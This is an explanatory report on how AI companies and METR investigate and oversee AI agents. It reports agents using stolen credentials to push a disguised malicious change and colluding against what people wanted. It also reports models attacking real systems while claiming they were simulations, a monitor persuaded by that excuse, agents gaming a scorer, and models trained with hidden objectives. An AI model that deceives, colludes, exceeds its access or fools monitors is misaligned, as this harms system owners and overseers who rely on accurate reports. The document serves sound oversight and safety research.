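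Overly charitable summaries were harder to catch than those mistakes, which were plain once somebody noticed them. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that wrote up the case did not clearly state that this was deceptive. The investigators asked another copy of the same model for a second opinion, and it suggested that the first agent might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

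METR's explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It might do the same with any company's agents, so this was not necessarily a bias toward OpenAI's models. The investigators could have tested this by giving it similar transcripts from another company's model, or by asking another company's model to read these, though OpenAI would probably have hesitated to send its confidential records to a rival. METR also suspected that the summaries made the agents' teamwork look more impressive than it was, so the bias did not necessarily work in OpenAI's favour.

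The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. During the incident, instances of the model had worked with other agents on things they knew nobody wanted them to do. Reading about that collusion might also have made the analysis agents more likely to collude. The investigators noticed no specific lie but were not confident they would have detected one.

These doubts affect some conclusions more than others. Anyone with the data can recount the messages. The investigators could also test whether they had enough data. For their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the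 transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. It then provided nearly all the rest, and all the graphs in the final report use this fuller set.

A more doubtful conclusion is that the agents seldom tried to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. It depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's searches of all the transcripts, which found only fairly weak examples. A lenient reader that explained away stronger examples would have reported the same result. In one example, an agent had looked for a method that would seem less suspicious, and an analysis agent argued, perhaps correctly, that this was not really concerning because the suspicion would come from software, not a person. OpenAI's own monitoring had also found nothing notable, but it was unfinished, and OpenAI was not a neutral judge.

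METR defended its use of AI, arguing that a similar investigation without it would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. This is easy to believe. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them. METR also conceded that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors its agents made.

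The defence justifies using an AI model but does not show that one model was enough. Three people could have read 300 randomly chosen passages of 2,000 words each in about 40 hours between them, and compared their impressions with the model's. The passages might have been too hard to understand out of context, as the investigators had found with shorter extracts. The investigators could also have planted invented passages containing clear deception to see how many the model reported. Either check would have taken up much of a short visit, but would have given readers some idea of how lenient the summaries were.

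OpenAI could also remove any information from the report that was not already public, although METR said it knew of no important removal that the text did not mention. The investigators admitted that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. They had nevertheless done work that many companies would not have allowed, and they published the weaknesses of their main instrument in detail.

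### A monitor that believed the excuse

Anthropic had similar trouble when it used Claude to investigate Claude. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. To find the incidents quickly, Anthropic had relied on agents to decide which transcripts might be affected, and about 141,000 went into the scan. The agents missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missing set, the one involving the early version of Opus 4.6.

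In the second, much wider search, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It depended less on an agent's judgment about where to look, but still relied on Claude to judge what had happened.

In July, Anthropic also said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as the models had regularly said in their reasoning. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Blake Lemoine had made a similar mistake with LaMDA, though researchers could at least test the belief that Anthropic had described.

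The researchers tested whether Claude Mythos 5, which was responsible for the most serious of the incidents, had attacked because it thought nothing was real. They went back to particular points in the transcript, changed the evidence the model saw and let it continue. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it behaved in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. If it had attacked because it thought nothing was real, the weaker evidence should have changed its behavior more.

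Anthropic then checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. Other safeguards, which block actions as they happen, would have stopped the incident.

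A further experiment suggests a way to make such a model harder to mislead. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the original had received from the computer systems, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise the systems as real. A difference between models cannot explain this result, because the copies were the same model as the original, but they had not read the argument for continuing.

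This is a kind of blinding. Investigators could give one grader only the agent's actions and their results, give another the full transcript, and have a person examine the cases where the two disagree. They would still need the full transcript because some misbehaviour is obvious only from the reasoning, as when o3's reasoning described what its altered scorer would do. A grader that sees only the actions would also sometimes flag an agent that really was in a simulation.

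## Models as alignment researchers, and the people who check them, 2025 to 2026

Besides grading transcripts, developers would like models to invent ways of making other models safer, run the experiments and interpret the results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the case for this in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* If AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI, safety researchers may have only months to solve problems that would normally take years. Thousands of copies of a capable model could do far more research in that time than people could. The model would only have to be about as good as the best human researchers, and a model like that should be easier to make safe than its much stronger successors.

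Carlsmith thought judging the research might be one of the hardest parts of using models as alignment researchers. Some alignment research is easy to check by experiment, because researchers can train a model with a new method and see whether it lies less often. Other research is closer to philosophy, such as an argument that a system much cleverer than its overseers will still accept correction from them. People who have studied such questions for years disagree about what a good answer would look like. A model might also sabotage the research, or the work might take too long. Carlsmith still believed there was a real chance of success, partly because models could do the experimental research first and the results might help people judge the rest.

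Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, even if it has no bad intentions, because flawed human judgment lets its errors through. Suppose a model writes 100 arguments that a new system is safe, ten contain a serious mistake, and human reviewers catch eight of those. If its developer then trains the next model to write arguments that reviewers approve, the training rewards the two flawed arguments they missed along with the 90 sound ones. The next model may make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may miss a larger share of them.

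### Ten failures that researchers can measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner avoided this problem in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) by choosing ten failures that existing tests could measure. These included sycophancy, deception, leaking private information, making claims that a source does not support, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each of the three researchers worked at Anthropic, in its fellowship programme or at the University of California, Berkeley, and their automated researchers were agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

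The agents tried to fix one failure at a time in a small model that anyone can download. Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about half an hour. They shared their results, so they could build on each other's methods. They were not allowed to train the small model on a stronger model's answers, so any improvement had to come from the method itself.

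A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the combined score. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the training had closed. If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the training had closed half the gap. The program combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root, so one poor result lowers the total sharply. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 23%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 35%. The program also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

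The agents knew which benchmarks they were optimising, though they never saw the test questions. For each failure, the researchers also kept back a benchmark that the agents did not know about. For all ten failures, the method that scored highest on the known benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden one. If training had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about once in 1,000 attempts. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and usually still worked in Petri, an auditing tool that tests models in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

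To compare the agents with people, the researchers recruited 28 specialists with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to write down a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while a specialist earned $150.

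Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favoured the agents. The specialists could not test and refine their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. If all the methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 would be expected to score about 8 points above its true value, and the best of four human ideas about 3 points above. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and passed the tests of general ability, which a specialist who could run experiments might have fixed in an afternoon.

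Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help them either. But agents without one had still read the published research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the small model on its own non-flattering answers, building on a 2023 paper by human researchers. So the result shows that the agents could choose a promising approach without personal advice, but not that they could manage without earlier human research.

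Opus 4.8 also did much of the checking. One copy read each agent's code and approved it before training. After the runs, a monitor searched for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the cases the monitor flagged. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a confirmed cheat, but 2.4% is a minimum, because an agent and a monitor built on the same model may both treat the same shortcut as acceptable. The hidden benchmark was a stronger safeguard because the operating system kept the agents from reading it, regardless of how the monitor judged their code.

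In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. This is closer to developers' eventual goal of having one model help align a stronger successor. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had used only about 2,400 training examples. But it was optimising the Petri score, which the main study had used as an independent test, so the 65% is weaker evidence that the fix would carry over to other situations.

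### Failures without a benchmark

Ten successes out of ten on failures with benchmarks are weaker evidence about an eleventh without one than they would be if researchers had picked all eleven at random. A benchmark may be missing because the failure is rare, because it is new, or because nobody knows how to recognise it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in 2025, so an automated researcher looking only at OpenAI's test scores that week would have had no reason to work on the problem.

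Even within a single failure, the agents' success depended on what they measured. When they optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Using several benchmarks from different sources helped, presumably because a narrow trick was less likely to work on all of them. A company could add more benchmarks for deception, but only for the kinds of deception it had thought of.

Some failures are also slow to measure. The agents could try 150 methods because each needed only half an hour of training. If a failure appeared only after three days of continuous work, five agents would need about three months to test 150 methods, even if training took no time. Chen and his colleagues worry that alignment research could therefore fall behind capabilities research, which often gives quicker feedback. They also did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive further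 training on other tasks.

Other questions have no known answer that researchers can withhold. One example is whether a training method will still work on a model that can recognise every test its overseers know how to design. An agent could write a persuasive paper about this, but people would have to judge the argument. The August study deliberately avoided such questions, so it offers little insight into them.

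### The auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a Claude model a hidden fault for other teams to find. They trained it to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, even when this made its answers worse for users. The training included documents describing invented biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and the model learned to add chocolate to dishes where it did not belong. It also exploited some biases that the documents described but that it had never practised exploiting, which suggested that it had learned a general objective and not only separate habits.

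Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three teams could examine the model's internal settings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, like an ordinary customer, and did not find it. With so few teams, this is weak evidence that access made the difference. If access did not matter and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance it would be the fourth. But it makes sense that access helped, because the training data included documents describing the biases, and the successful teams could search for them.

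An objective that arises by accident may leave no such documents. The game also had no control. Every team investigated the altered model, so the game could not show how often the same teams would have reported a sinister objective in a normal one.

Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the puzzle to AI agents. It reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that a single agent solved it 13% of the time, and that combining the results of many investigations raised this to 42%. These agents are now more than a year old, and planted faults are a good way to test their successors because developers can measure improvement without relying on how thorough an agent's report seems.

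### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

Rival companies have a reason to look for each other's faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some outer safeguards turned off, and published the results in August.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated requests for serious misuse, while o3 behaved as well as or better than Claude Opus 4 in most of Anthropic's tests. All of both companies' models except o3 were sometimes sycophantic. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed the order of priority among their instructions well, but were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to some attempts to make them break their rules. On questions designed to make a model invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models refused less often and invented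 more.

It isn't obvious which company did better on those last questions. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 27 right, while another answers 90 and gets 70 right. The second gives 17 more false answers but also 43 more correct ones. Each developer could honestly choose a measure that ranks its own model first, as in the papers that Raquel Norel surveyed. Publishing both companies' results made such a choice harder to hide.

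The companies did not present the exercise as an exact ranking. Each knew its own models better than the other's, and Anthropic had developed many of its scenarios while testing Claude. Neither gave the other its models' internal settings or training data, so both were in roughly the same position as the team that failed the auditing game. Such tests can reveal bad behaviour that appears in a conversation, but are less likely to uncover its cause or faults that appear only in unusual circumstances.

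Access to a rival's model also depends on goodwill. In early August 2025, before the results came out, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's commercial access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety tests, but Anthropic could easily end that arrangement too.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed a series of reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and judged the risk from harmful actions by Anthropic's models to be very low but not negligible. METR (2025) read the drafts and asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review changed several times as a result. Anthropic could therefore correct weak arguments before publication, but readers of only the final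 versions could not easily tell how much help it had needed.

In later reviews, METR judged Anthropic's conclusions separately from the arguments for them. In its review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how likely the company's alignment tests were to reveal a problem if one existed. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. An internal reviewer who already believed the conclusion might well have overlooked the gap in the argument.

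By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent some of the possible harm. It bases the claim about hidden misalignment on its experience with earlier models, its knowledge of its training methods, and its tests of the current models. These reasons overlap, as they did in its argument about Opus 4.6. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

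In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

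A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is safe for now, whether or not it is aligned. Its successor may be capable enough that safety depends on alignment training and safeguards, which METR found less convincing. The agreement in October therefore gives little reassurance about later models.

Capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, and when an outside evaluator's tests become too easy, it has to rely more on the model's developer. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

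Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It did neither, and its feedback led only to small changes that didn't affect the conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such critical conclusions through, but METR had to write the review knowing that Anthropic could block it.

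### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared the idea to government supervisors sometimes working inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) examined how this could work in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They pointed out that most outside evaluators had tested models through the same kind of connection customers use, and so could not see how a company monitors and restricts the models its own staff use. There had been two short trials of deeper access. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company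 had not known about. The second was the six-day Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI.

They recommend that evaluators work inside a company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. Evaluators should see what the company's own risk assessors can see, and a company that refuses a request should explain why. The company could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings that merely make it look bad. If managers did not deal with a serious problem, the evaluators could take it to the board or another oversight body. Continuous access would also make it harder for a company to improve appearances before a visit.

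On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with this kind of access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what the team published. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

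Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's criteria for independence cover shares in the company and dependence on it, but friendships are harder to regulate. Friendships probably matter less when an evaluator is looking for a flaw in a monitoring system than when it is deciding whether to call a risk report inadequate. METR did use that sort of language in October, which counts against the strongest version of the objection.

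Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor, but Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. An evaluator without legal powers can find faults, as METR did in March, but it cannot make a company fix them or continue the arrangement afterwards.

Gyges also considers METR understaffed. Six people could read only a tiny fraction of Anthropic's transcripts, so they will need AI to choose and summarise most of what they see. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the evaluators can use Anthropic's internal tools. If those tools run on Claude, METR will have the same problem it had at OpenAI, where its main tool was also one of the systems it was studying.

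More access also makes a review harder to publish. On 5 November METR released two documents that drew on extensive private information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

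That is a legitimate reason, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could make the danger worse. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material, describe it in general terms and state which conclusions depended on it. But much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, so readers had to trust METR's judgment where it mattered most. The shallower October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed, appeared without redactions. Anthropic could let a second evaluator study the removed evidence before seeing METR's conclusions. If the two evaluators disagreed, readers would at least know how much depended on judgment.

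Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, has a more basic concern about outside approval, which is that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Good results on alignment benchmarks might only mean that training taught the models to game them. An accountant can compare a company's books with agreed rules, but an AI evaluator often has to decide what would count as evidence. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the evidence, so that other researchers can argue about it and develop better standards.

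### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* reported that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and that some of the material they allegedly shared might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

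Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job, and that he had received no further details. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, also reports that Balesni believes the company fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

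OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly explain what the researchers had shared or which rules they had broken.

The public evidence does not show who is right, and parts of both accounts could be true. An employee might break a real confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company might enforce the rule more strictly because it disliked what the evaluator was learning. An outsider would need to see the messages, the rules in force at the time, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases unrelated to safety to settle this.

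The dismissals could make evaluators less effective even if OpenAI was justified. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged people there from disagreeing openly about safety. An employee who notices a gap in the company's monitoring might now wait for a lawyer's approval before mentioning it to METR, or not mention it at all. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies and evaluators agree on access, confidentiality and legal protections before an assessment begins. OpenAI could also publish the rules for what its staff may tell an evaluator, so that employees know what they can say without risking their jobs.
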